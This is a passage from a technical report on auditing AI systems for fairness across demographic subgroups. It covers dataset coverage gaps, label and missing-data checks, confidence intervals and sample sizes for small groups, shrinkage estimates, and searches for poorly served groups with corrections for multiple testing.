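The result is a list of the broadest gaps, which the researchers call maximal uncovered patterns. The search can be very large, since ten attributes with five values each give about 60 million patterns. Asudeh and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a complete list in a practical time for every dataset, but the search can be fast on real data. On a million Airbnb listings, their programs handled 17 yes-or-no attributes in under two minutes. A search limited to single values and pairs took about ten seconds for 35 attributes. This limit is often sensible because the broad gaps usually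 matter most.

The researchers tried the method on COMPAS records for 6,889 people, using sex, age band, race and marital status and requiring at least 10 records per group. Each value on its own met that minimum, but the search found 65 gaps in combinations of values, 19 of which involved just two attributes. For example, the data included only two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had offended several times.

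The researchers then tested whether such gaps matter. They set aside 20 of the 100 Hispanic women in the data and trained a model on all the other groups plus 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of the remaining Hispanic women. With none, the model was right less than half the time for the 20 women set aside. Accuracy for these women rose as the researchers added records, with smaller gains after about 40. Overall accuracy stayed at 76% throughout, which shows why it is a poor guide to coverage. The test is small, since each woman accounts for five percentage points, and the label was based on people's number of prior offences instead of what they did later.

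Asudeh and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 30 records, a statistical rule of thumb, but this is only a starting point. When they removed all women of "other" races from the training data, accuracy for that group was 39%, and when they did the same for men of "other" races, it was 59%. The men probably resembled the rest of the data more closely, so a model could learn more about them from other people's records.

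The method also counts records regardless of outcome. In the screening example, the 300 records meet a minimum of 30, but the 15 positive cases do not. A developer should therefore apply the minimum to people with the outcome as well as to all records.

A second program looks for the fewest new records that would fill the gaps. One person's record can fill several. For the COMPAS data, the suggestions included widowed Hispanic people aged 20 to 40 and divorced people of "other" races.

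Counting is harder for images, because someone has to label the attributes first. FairFace, a collection of face photographs, was designed to be balanced across race, age and gender. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025) sorted FairFace's 86,744 training images into 126 groups that combined these attributes, and found that the groups were not balanced. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) measured how well datasets covered pairs of a category and a visible feature. In Derm7pt, a dataset of skin lesions, 33.9% of the pairs had a coverage score below 0.05. In CUB, a dataset of birds, 53.9% had no coverage, though many of those gaps may be harmless, since a species can lack a feature.

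### Missing values, labels and equipment

Some records may be unusable because they are incomplete. Suppose a blood test is missing for 40% of the group in the screening example and for 10% of everyone else. If the developer drops incomplete records, 180 of the group's 300 remain, including about nine positive cases, and the group's share of the dataset falls from 3% to 2%. The developer should therefore calculate how often each field is missing in each group before deciding how to handle the gaps. Alderman and colleagues also ask for the reasons data are missing. For instance, people who cannot afford to travel to appointments will have fewer test results, and a model may treat a missing test as a sign of good health.

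Labels need a similar comparison. Reviewers can relabel a random sample from each group without knowing which group each person belongs to, and the developer can compare how often the new labels differ from the originals in each group. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found wrong "no finding" labels on chest X-rays were about equally common across race and sex, but more common for patients over 80.

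Each group's records should also come from a variety of sites and devices. If all 300 of a group's records came from one clinic with an old camera, a model could not separate the features of the group from those of the camera. A table of groups by site and device will show this problem. Devices can also be less accurate for some people. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, overestimate it in people with darker skin.

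### Comparing the dataset with incoming records

Checks on named attributes can miss differences in attributes that nobody chose to check. A developer can look for these differences by training a classifier to distinguish the dataset's records from recent records from where the system will be used. In this method, called a classifier two-sample test, the developer takes equal numbers of records from both sources, labels each by its source, trains the classifier on some and tests it on the rest. This requires neither outcomes nor the system's predictions. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) reviews a study that used the method on a system for diabetic eye disease. The classifier detected changes in image quality, patients' other illnesses and demographics. It outperformed traditional statistical tests but needed more data.

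The classifier is usually scored by the chance that it rates a random incoming record as more likely to be incoming than a random record from the dataset. A score of 0.5 means that it cannot tell the two sources apart, and 1.0 means that it always can. Small samples can move the score away from 0.5 by luck, so the developer should retrain the classifier several times with shuffled source labels to see what scores chance alone produces.

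A score near 0.5 is weak evidence that a dataset covers a small group well. If the only difference in the screening example were the group's share, 3% in the dataset and 12% among incoming patients, even the best possible classifier would score just 0.545, so a fourfold shortfall would look like almost no difference. Running the comparison within the group can show whether its few records resemble its incoming patients, but the group's share needs a separate check.

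A high score can be just as misleading, because a new date format may be enough for the classifier to tell which dataset a record came from. The developer should find out which features the classifier relies on, remove the trivial ones and train it again. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) notes that analysts often use simpler tests on one feature at a time to locate the source of a difference.

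### Subgroup learnability

Counting a group's records does not show how hard the group is for a model to learn. Gulamali and colleagues introduced "subgroup learnability" in 2025 to address this, with a method called AEquity. It trains a small network to compress and reconstruct records, using samples of different sizes. It estimates how much data a group needs for a given outcome from how the error falls as the sample grows. The developer compares each group's estimate with the estimate for both groups combined.

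| What the estimates show | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The combined estimate is no higher than that of the better-represented group | Too few records from the other group | Collect equal numbers from both |
| Combining the groups raises the estimate | One group's cases are more varied | Collect from the disadvantaged group only |
| The groups' estimates differ for the same label | The label may mean different things in each group | Try another label |

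The method can flag possible bias using little data. Gulamali and colleagues applied it to the cost-prediction case that Obermeyer and colleagues had studied, using 1,024 records, or 3% of those available. Among patients with high total costs, the estimated amounts of data for Black and white patients differed by a factor of about 1.4 (0.47 on a logarithmic scale). When the label was the number of chronic conditions, there was no clear difference. The method identified the biased label, but the researchers already knew which label was biased.

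The method's advice on collecting data has weaker support. On chest X-rays, following it narrowed the gap in scores between Black and white patients by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. For a collapsed lung section (atelectasis), the score for Black patients rose from 0.64 to 0.69 and the score for white patients hardly changed. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the gap narrowed while both groups' scores fell by about 0.04. In a national health survey, the estimate was 7.0 for white patients, 7.0 for both groups combined and 6.6 for Black patients. Under the method's own rule, these figures do not clearly support collecting more records from Black patients, but the researchers did so and the gap in predicting deaths still narrowed. A developer should check any such recommendation on a small batch of new data first.

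Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI*, use the term more broadly. For them, a subgroup is learnable if the available samples, outcomes, labels, measurements and sites are sufficient to estimate the patterns that matter for the intended use. Their indicators include:

- the number of people in the group and the number with the outcome
- how complete and how certain the labels are
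- the share of missing values
- the variety of sites and devices
- whether the same features stay important when the data change
- whether there are enough records to examine combinations of attributes

They also list the model's performance, its calibration and the width of its confidence intervals. Measuring these requires a trained model, so the assessment starts with the data and continues through testing.

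The framework's main advance over a simple count is that it calls on the developer to act if a group is not learnable. Lee and colleagues want the developer to collect more data, narrow the intended use, warn users explicitly, test the system elsewhere or not release it. A general remark about limitations is not enough. In the screening example, the region might have a specialist continue to review every member of the group until it has more than 15 positive cases. However, Lee and colleagues set no numerical thresholds, and nobody has yet tested the framework in practice.

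### Dataset documentation

A developer who did not collect the data may be unable to run some of these checks. For example, only the dataset's creators may know that it excludes patients who did not speak the local language. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the STANDING Together recommendations, which address this problem with 18 items for creators of health datasets and 11 for users. Creators should describe which groups are present, which are missing and why, how they sampled the data and assigned the labels, and how missing values differ between groups. Users should report the effects of these limitations and the system's performance by group.

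Existing templates for documenting datasets only partly cover the recommendations for creators. Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, broke these recommendations into 51 pieces of information and compared them with five templates. The best match, Healthsheet, includes 29 of them. Thirteen are in none of the five, including attempts to reduce bias and the bias that labelling can introduce.

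Few health datasets have such documents. Heinke and colleagues found 260 completed documents, of which 18 described health datasets. Of the 1,332 works they analysed that cite Datasheets, the best-known template, only 64 contained or mentioned a completed one. The work involved is one likely reason, as their own Healthsheet took more than 15 people over two months. In a survey of 29 specialists, most ratings from dataset users described the documents as useful. The searches took place in 2024, before the final STANDING Together recommendations came out, so they reflect earlier practice. They may also have missed documents inside companies, and they do not show whether documentation makes systems fairer.

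Evidence on the recommendations themselves is even more limited. In *Data Fit for Health Equity*, Laws and Cockburn (2025) say that the UK and Australian medical device regulators and the UK's Medical Research Council have acknowledged the recommendations, which Laws helped to write. Laws and Cockburn also say that adoption needs to improve and that tools for applying the recommendations are lacking.

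### What composition checks miss

A dataset can have enough records for every group and still produce a biased system. The hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had plenty of records for Black patients, but the system was trained to predict the cost of care, which was a poor measure of how much care patients needed. Counting records also doesn't reveal wrong labels, including those that reflect prejudice. Blind reviewers can catch careless labels, but they will miss prejudiced ones if they share the prejudice of the people who assigned them.

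Groups that nobody recorded are the hardest to find. A search for uncovered combinations can only combine values in the dataset, so it cannot detect a lack of disabled people if there is no field for disability. Creators also sometimes merge small groups into "other", or delete people who do not fit the available categories, such as patients whose gender is neither male nor female. Comparing the dataset's categories with those in a census or survey will reveal some of these omissions. Developers will find others only by asking the people who are likely to be missing.

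### What synthetic data can add

Synthetic data are computer-generated records made to resemble real ones. They can help a developer balance a training set, or check that software handles rare combinations without crashing. They may also add knowledge that the original dataset lacks. *Explanatory Debiasing* proposes that specialists guide how records are generated for underrepresented groups, since they know which combinations of values are plausible.

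Synthetic records cannot supply facts about a group that are missing from the data and unknown to the specialists. If the region used its 15 positive cases to generate 1,000 more, the new records would vary the features of those 15 people. A form of the disease that none of them had would probably still be absent. Any error in the original labels would be repeated many times, and the dataset would wrongly pass a coverage check that counted the new records. Alderman and colleagues warn that synthetic records can introduce new bias and ask creators to declare them. Gulamali and colleagues add that models can deteriorate when they learn repeatedly from generated data, so generating records does not replace collecting good data.

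The limit on synthetic data is stricter for testing than for training. Lee and colleagues accept that synthetic data may help with tests but say it does not establish how a system performs locally. A developer can train on a mix of real and synthetic data if it helps, but should measure each group's errors on real people and leave synthetic records out of the coverage count.

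## Measuring error rates in small groups

A test set can include hundreds of people from a group and still give a poor estimate of how often the system makes mistakes on them. In the eye screening example, a test set that matched the population would include 240 members of the group, but only the 12 with the disease would count towards the true positive rate.

### How to run a disaggregated evaluation

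1. Choose the groups, the measure and the tolerance margin, which is the size of gap above which someone must act. Making these choices before seeing any results stops the results from influencing them.
2. Take cases that the model did not learn from, with each person's group and outcome.
3. For each group, count the cases on which the measure depends, such as the people with the outcome for the true positive rate.
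4. Calculate each group's rate, with an interval that shows how uncertain it is.
5. Subtract each group's rate from that of a reference group, usually a large one, and calculate an interval for the difference.

The results table should show the counts from step 3 beside the rates, and these should be counts of people, because several records from one person add less information than the same number from different people. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) analysed 4,282 speech recordings from 105 speakers. When it treated every recording as independent, it found evidence that the effect of race on error rates depended on sex. That evidence disappeared when it used one average per speaker.

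Some evaluators set a minimum count. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports a group's selection rate only if the group has at least 100 test records, and its error rates only if it has at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases. Those minimums are low enough to leave error rates uncertain. If a system finds 24 of 30 positive cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes test groups in juvenile reoffending data that were too small to support any firm statement about fairness, even after the researchers had dropped groups below a minimum size.

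### The worst case that an overall figure allows

Many developers publish only an overall figure. An overall true positive rate does limit how badly a system can perform for one group, but the limit is loose. Let *x* be the group's share of all the people who have the condition. The overall rate, or sensitivity, is then a weighted average:

S_overall = *x* × S_group + (1 − *x*) × S_rest

The group's rate is lowest when the system finds every case outside the group, so that S_rest equals 1. Solving for the group's rate gives:

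S_min = 1 − (1 − S_overall) / *x*

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to Lunit Insight CXR, a product that reads chest X-rays. Its sensitivity averaged 84% across 27 studies, and women averaged 47% of the patients. At that sensitivity, the product misses 16 of every 100 people with the condition. If 47 of those 100 were women and all 16 missed cases were among them, the product would detect the condition in only 31 of the 47 women, or 66%.

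This calculation uses women's share of all patients, but *x* has to be their share of patients with the condition, which can be different. If women were only 40% of the patients with the condition, the minimum would be 60%. For small groups, the formula rules out almost no possible sensitivities. Asian patients typically made up 14% of the datasets that recorded race or ethnicity, and for a group with 14% of the positive cases, the minimum is zero whenever overall sensitivity is 86% or lower.

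The worst case is unlikely, since it requires the system to make no errors for everyone else. But a system with a much more ordinary pattern of errors can also pass an overall audit. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) considers a system that is allowed to fail in at most 5% of cases. It fails in 15% of cases from a group that makes up 1% of the population, and in 2% of all others. This system would pass an audit of 400 random cases, about four of them from the group, with a probability of 0.85. Auditing the group reliably would take 312 cases from that group, and an auditor sampling at random from the whole population would need about 31,200 cases to get that many.

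### The Wilson interval

A rate measured on a few cases needs a confidence interval. The textbook method takes the measured rate *r* from *n* cases and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), but it is unreliable for small groups. If the screening system finds 10 of the 12 people with the disease, the interval runs from 62% to 104%. If it finds all 12, the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, as if there were no uncertainty.

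The Wilson interval avoids both problems. With *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

centre = (*r* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* / (1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)

The centre of the interval lies between the measured rate and 50%, and moves closer to the measured rate as *n* grows. For 10 cases out of 12, the interval runs from 55% to 95%, and for 12 out of 12, it runs from 76% to 100%.

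| People with the condition | Found by the system | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 40 | 32 | 65% to 90% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared methods for calculating confidence intervals on simulated tests of language models, where the true rate was known. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the data, also contained it less than 95% of the time in small samples. Wilson intervals, which are available in standard software, performed well.

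Researchers can also use the interval to plan a study. Walston and colleagues consider a tuberculosis detector with a sensitivity near 90%. They calculate that a study needs 139 men and 139 women with tuberculosis to measure this sensitivity to within 5 percentage points for each sex. (The formula above gives almost the same number, 141.) If 10% of patients have the disease, the study needs about 1,400 patients of each sex, or 2,800 in total. One published study with this prevalence had 1,232 patients.

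Even 2,800 patients would be too few to compare the sexes precisely. Both rates are uncertain, so the interval for the difference between them would extend about 7 percentage points either way.

### Reporting by group in radiology

The tuberculosis example comes from a wider review of AI products for radiology. Walston and colleagues searched a register of products and the medical database PubMed in November 2024. They found 545 studies that tested 252 commercially available products on patients.

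Of these studies, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age or race and ethnicity. Only 83 reported the product's performance for any of these groups, and six of those left out the number of patients in the groups. The other 77 studies, 14% of the total, have results that other researchers can use, and they cover 52 products. Only eight studies gave both the number of patients and the performance for each racial or ethnic group.

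Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report performance by group. The estimated odds rose by 3.9% per publication year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 4.1% to a rise of 12.7%, so the review neither shows nor rules out an improvement. It also found no significant link between such reporting and manufacturer funding.

The review then checked 21 datasets from studies of tuberculosis detectors. Fourteen of them may have had too few patients of at least one sex to meet the 5-point standard. The total number of patients was a poor guide. A dataset of 929 people was large enough because more than half had tuberculosis. Another had 5,887 people, but only about 16 had the disease, so it would have needed more than 51,000 patients of each sex.

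One author designed the review and did the searching, which could have affected the choice of studies. The review also covers only published work, so it would miss any results by group that manufacturers haven't released.

### How noise creates an apparent gap

Many evaluations report the absolute gap between groups, which ignores which group did better. This makes the gap look larger, on average, than it is. Suppose the true positive rate is 80% in both groups, and the smaller group has 40 people with the condition. The measured rate in that group will typically be several points above or below 80%. Signed gaps would average out to about zero over many evaluations, but absolute gaps would not, because they are never negative.

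When the true gap between two groups is zero, the average absolute gap measured is still about 0.8 times the standard error of the difference. With 40 positive cases in the smaller group and very many in the larger one, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/40), or 6.3 points, so the average absolute gap is about 5 points. It would be about 10 points with 10 positive cases and about 2.5 with 160. An organisation with a tolerance margin of 5 points would often investigate a gap that did not exist.

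Comparing the best group with the worst increases the effect of sampling error. If ten groups each have 40 positive cases and the same true rate of 80%, the best and worst measured rates will differ by about 19 points on average by chance alone. This difference grows with the number of groups, so the same problem affects an auditor who searches many groups for high error rates.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that six common ways of summarising differences between groups all have this flaw. They propose a correction based on the variance, which is the average squared distance of the groups' rates from their mean. The steps are:

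1. Calculate the variance of the measured rates across groups.
2. Calculate the sampling variance of each group's rate, which for a proportion is *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*, and average these.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first. If the result is negative, record zero.

In the ten-group example, both figures would be about 40 squared points, so the corrected variance would be close to zero. An interval around it needs a second correction, because bootstrap resampling adds noise again. In simulations with 100 equally well-served groups, ordinary bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even with the first correction. Intervals that were also corrected for the resampling noise contained it more than 99% of the time.

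Lum and colleagues then tested a model that predicts high incomes from US census data. The usual method indicated that the model's true positive rate definitely varied by race and by age. After the correction, the intervals for race and age both included zero. The smallest age band held only 0.1% of the test data.

### How many cases it takes to detect a gap

Extra cases reduce both the inflation and the width of the interval. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for how many an auditor needs. For the true positive rate, the total number of people with the condition is:

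*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / (gap − tolerance))²

Here *s* is √(*r*(1 − *r*)) for each group. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power (the chance of detecting the gap). The tolerance in the table is zero.

| True positive rates | Gap | People with the condition, both groups together | People tested if 5% have the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 20 points | 156 | about 3,100 |
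| 80% and 70% | 10 points | 579 | about 11,600 |
| 80% and 75% | 5 points | 2,179 | about 43,600 |

Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. Showing that a 10-point gap exceeds a tolerance of 5 points is as demanding as detecting a 5-point gap, and requires about 2,300 people with the condition.

These figures assume the auditor can take roughly equal numbers from each group. In an example from Singh and colleagues, an income model had a true positive rate of 79% for white people and 68% for Black people. Detecting this gap required a sample of 1,379 people with the best split between the groups. Only 7% of the people in the data were Black, so a simple random sample would have needed to be more than four times as large. Detecting a 9-point gap in the share of people flagged required only 855 people, because that measure uses everyone in the sample.

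The formula requires a guess at the rates the audit is supposed to measure. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) replaces the single guess with a range of plausible values. The researcher then chooses a sample size that has, for example, a 90% chance of giving a narrow enough interval. The same calculation works within a minority group.

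In a very small group, a test may be unable to detect a gap of any size. If a system rejects half of all applicants, it will reject all four members of a group by chance one time in 16 (6.25%), so even that result isn't significant at the 5% level. Ferrara calculates the smallest disparity that a test can detect for groups of different sizes. In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected a 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when the group had five members, and in about 95% when it had 120.

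### Getting more out of the available cases

**Pooling results over time.** An organisation that can't find more people now can combine results from several months or years, but this can be slow. If the screening programme sees 12 people with eye disease from the group each year, it will need almost 12 years to reach the 139 in the tuberculosis example. Pooling also assumes that the gap stayed the same. If the system favoured one group in the first year and the other in the second, the combined figures could show no gap.

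The organisation should add up the counts from all periods before it calculates the gap, because averaging each period's absolute gap does not remove the inflation caused by noise. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) illustrates this with an original model that has no gap and an updated version that has a gap of 5 points. In each period the auditor has 500 relevant cases from one group and 2,000 from the other. Noise adds about 2 points to the original model's absolute gap but almost nothing to the updated model's, so the measured increase averages 3 points instead of 5. Averaging over ten periods reduces the spread of the estimates by about two-thirds, but they still centre on 3 points.

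**Borrowing information from other groups.** A shrinkage estimate moves a small group's measured rate towards the average of all groups. In one common version, called empirical Bayes, the estimate keeps this fraction of the measured distance from the average:

variance between groups / (variance between groups + sampling variance of the group's rate)

Suppose the groups' true rates average 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 points (a variance of 25), and a group with 40 positive cases has a measured rate of 70%. The sampling variance of that measured rate is about 40, so the estimate lies 25/(25 + 40) of the way from the average to the measured rate, at about 76%. With 400 positive cases and the same measured rate, the sampling variance would be about 4 and the estimate about 71%.

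Herlihy and colleagues propose a more flexible method, based on regression. It estimates each intersectional group's rate from separate effects for race, age and sex, an effect specific to that group, and other facts such as the number of earlier hospital visits. A penalty pushes effects towards zero unless the data support them. With no penalty, the method returns the ordinary measured rates, and with a very strong one, it gives every group the same rate. The researchers choose the penalty's strength by testing how well the estimates predict held-back data.

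Regression and two simpler shrinkage methods were tested on a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The sample of 5,000 patients included 620 women over 80, but only six of those women were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of race, age and sex had fewer than 25 patients. When checked against the full set of 73,988 admissions, all three methods were much more accurate than rates calculated separately for each group, especially for the small groups. The regression's intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true rate about as often as they should.

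However, shrinkage can hide a real problem. If the group in the earlier example truly had a rate of 70%, the estimate of 76% would remove more than half of the gap. The risk is greatest when a problem affects only one small combination, such as Hispanic women over 80, because the method uses data from other groups to make up for the small sample. Evaluators should therefore publish the raw rates and counts alongside the adjusted rates. Herlihy and colleagues tested their method in only two settings and recommend further checks before using it in others.

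**Bayesian intervals** start from a range of plausible rates, called a prior, and update it with the observed cases. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a prior that treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. For 10 cases out of 12, this prior gives almost the same interval as Wilson's method. The main advantage of the Bayesian approach is that it also gives probabilities for the gap itself.

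Suppose the system finds 28 of 40 cases in the smaller group and 320 of 400 in the larger one, a measured gap of 10 points. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −3 to 26 points, so the result isn't statistically significant. Still, there is about a 94% probability that the smaller group has the lower detection rate, and about a 78% probability that the gap exceeds 5 points. An organisation could reasonably act on those figures. But with very few cases, these probabilities depend heavily on the prior, and a prior based on other groups has the same drawback as shrinkage.

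### Why "no significant gap" does not mean equality

A test can miss a real gap because the group is too small. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, note that the audit's output then looks the same as if there were no gap. In their simulated medical data, the size of a gap relative to the smallest gap the test could detect predicted significant results better than the size of the gap alone. The attributes with the largest gaps did not always give significant results most often.

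Herlihy and colleagues found that the share of readmissions their diabetes model missed did not vary significantly between groups. Because the intervals were so wide, they concluded that the samples were too small, not that the model served the groups equally.

To support a claim of equality, an evaluator has to show that any remaining gap is smaller than the tolerance margin, so the whole interval must lie within the margin. The table applies this rule with a margin of 5 points. A positive gap means the smaller group has the lower rate.

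| Found in the smaller group | Found in the larger group | Measured gap | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 of 40 | 320 of 400 | 0 points | −10 to 15 | Not enough data |
| 28 of 40 | 320 of 400 | 10 points | −3 to 26 | Not enough data |
| 320 of 400 | 3,200 of 4,000 | 0 points | −4 to 4 | No gap above the margin |
| 280 of 400 | 3,200 of 4,000 | 10 points | 5.5 to 15 | Gap above the margin |

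In the first row the measured rates are identical, but the true gap could be as large as 15 points. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own software for approving medical treatment, uses a similar rule. It compares the intervals with a margin of 5 points and treats a comparison as inconclusive if its statistical power is below 80%.

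Borderline verdicts can also change for reasons unrelated to the people in the data. *Same Model, Different People* ran the same models under different numerical settings, such as lower precision. This changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose intervals included the 5-point limit, and none of the other 43.

An organisation that reports "not enough data" should also give the number of cases and the smallest gap it could have detected, so that readers know how large a gap could have been missed. Leaving the group out of the report, or merging it into "other", hides that information. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends looking for other kinds of evidence when someone suspects harm in a group too small to test. An auditor can examine which features the system uses, how group membership could affect them, and how staff make the final decision. In the screening example, the auditor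 could check whether the clinics that serve the group use older cameras, without needing more cases of eye disease.

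## Finding groups with high error rates that nobody named in advance

The evaluations described so far begin with a list of groups. An organisation can also search the test results for groups in which the system makes unusually many errors. Each group's error rate still needs an interval, but the search may cover thousands of groups.

### What a fixed list misses

A system can treat the sexes equally and the races equally while treating combinations of the two very unequally. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population split evenly by race and sex, and a system that flags every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else. It flags half of all men, half of all women, half of Black people and half of white people, so it satisfies statistical parity when either attribute is checked alone.

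Other failures depend on how a record was made. Ardic and Dinc (2026), in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, mention the manufacturer of a CT scanner and the sampling rate of a heart monitor. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a model for detecting enlarged hearts on 22,281 chest X-rays. The model found 59% of the enlarged hearts when the beam passed through the patient from back to front, but 46% when it passed from front to back, which makes every heart look bigger. The difference between men and women was only two points, so checking only demographic groups would have missed the 13-point gap. Some traits that matter, such as having a pacemaker, may not be in the records.

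A search needs limits on what counts as a group. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect model is unfair to the group made up of the people it got wrong. Nobody can use that group to predict whether the model will be wrong about the next person, so a useful definition has to use facts about people other than whether the model got them wrong.

### Searching combinations of recorded attributes

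The simplest search works through combinations of values in the same way as the coverage search by Asudeh and colleagues, skipping those with too few people, but it runs on test cases with known outcomes. It calculates the system's error rate for each remaining combination and lists those with the highest rates.

SliceFinder and SliceLine are two programs of this type. According to *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025), they differ in how they score errors, which combinations they skip and how they handle group size.

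Both programs need continuous attributes, such as age, divided into bands, which can hide failures. If errors rise sharply after 77, a band from 70 to 79 will mix a few badly served people with many well-served ones. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) avoids bands by sorting people by age and keeping a running total of how far each person's prediction error is from the average. If the total strays further than chance would explain, the program splits the data at that age and repeats the search within each part. It also distinguishes consistent bias, such as an essay-scoring system marking non-native speakers too low, from uneven accuracy, such as marking some of them accurately and others arbitrarily. In Debelak's simulations, the running total found more real differences than a version that repeatedly shuffled the data, and both kept false alarms at a satisfactory level.

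### Training a second model to predict the errors

An auditor can also train a second model to predict, from the recorded attributes, which cases the system gets wrong. A small decision tree suits this well because each of its end points is a group whose description people can read. In the eye screening example, the tree might split patients by clinic and then by age, and show that the system misses many cases among patients over 70 at one clinic.

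Suppose an auditor wants to check every group that a class of rules can define, such as all combinations of 30 yes-or-no attributes. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a badly treated group among them is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning, in which a program must find a rule that predicts labels slightly better than a trivial guess, even if no rule in the class fits them well. Computer scientists believe that no fast program can solve this for every dataset, even when the rules are simple combinations of attributes. The obstacle is computing time more than data, because each extra yes-or-no attribute at least doubles the number of groups, while the number of test cases needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

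A search over many attributes that finds nothing does not prove that every group is well served. But finding failing groups is equivalent to predicting errors within each dataset, so an ordinary learning method that can predict the errors in a particular dataset can also find the failing groups there. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search groups defined by 18 protected attributes in a dataset on crime. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) gives a fast method with a guarantee for a restricted version of the problem, and proves strong limits on extending it to richer sets of groups.

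### Clustering images and texts

Images and texts often have few recorded attributes. Bissoto and colleagues used a simplified version of Domino, a method that groups images by their content.

1. A general-purpose image model converts each X-ray into a list of numbers, its internal representation. Similar images get similar lists.
2. The auditor adds the tested model's prediction for each image.
3. A clustering program sorts the images into a fixed number of groups, 15 in this case.
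4. The auditor measures the error rates in each cluster.
5. To name a cluster, the auditor looks for recorded attributes that are much more common inside it than outside.

The clustering does not use true outcomes, although measuring the errors does. Some methods replace step 5 with an automatic description, which can be badly wrong. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) examined a set of women's faces that a model had misclassified. One naming program gave "native" as the explanation for the errors, and another gave "man".

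A cluster may also have no common theme to name. *HiBug2* (2025) therefore first uses software to label each image with visible attributes, then searches combinations of those labels for groups with high error rates. The labels make these groups easy to understand, but the search can find only failures that the labels describe.

### Testing thousands of groups at once

Suppose a dataset has five attributes with four values each. An auditor can define a group by picking one of the four values for each attribute or ignoring that attribute, which gives five options per attribute and 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. The combination that ignores every attribute is the whole population, so there are 3,124 groups. If the system serves all of them equally well and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, about 156 will show a statistically significant gap by chance.

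The remedy is to require stronger evidence of a gap for each group. This evidence is usually a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real gap.

| Rule for 3,124 groups | p-value a group needs | What the rule limits |
|---|---|---|
| Separate 5% tests | 0.05 | The chance of a false alarm in one group |
| Bonferroni | 0.000016 | The chance of any false alarm in the whole search, to 5% |
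| Benjamini–Hochberg, if it flags 50 groups | 0.0016 | The average share of flags that are false, to 10% |

The Bonferroni rule divides 5% by the number of groups, here 3,124, and flags each group whose p-value is at or below the result. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position *r* with 10% × *r* / 3,124. It finds the last position where the p-value is at or below this threshold and flags every group up to that position. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flags that are false.

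Another safeguard is held-out confirmation, in which the auditor searches one half of the test cases and then measures the chosen groups again in the other half. Of the 156 false alarms, about eight would pass a second 5% test by chance, four of them with the gap in the same direction as before. The second stage still needs a correction, but for 156 groups instead of 3,124. The second half also gives a fairer estimate of each gap's size, because a search tends to select groups whose gaps are exaggerated by chance.

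*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) shows how misleading an unconfirmed search can be. The researchers gave a language model 115 questions about documents, and it got 51% of them wrong. SliceLine found groups of questions with error rates of 85% to 93%. But none of the 41 question properties the researchers tested, such as text length, passed the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. In a separate analysis of the same data, one property had a gap of 36 points in the first half of the data and 5 points in the second.

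These checks also miss real gaps. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of 115 to 160 cases in which one property raised the error rate by 15 points. Their procedure, which compares real properties with randomly shuffled ones and then uses held-out cases, confirmed that property less than 10% of the time. For the procedure to confirm it 80% of the time, the gap had to be about 36 points, or 46 in the smallest audit.

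### Certifying groups and flagging them

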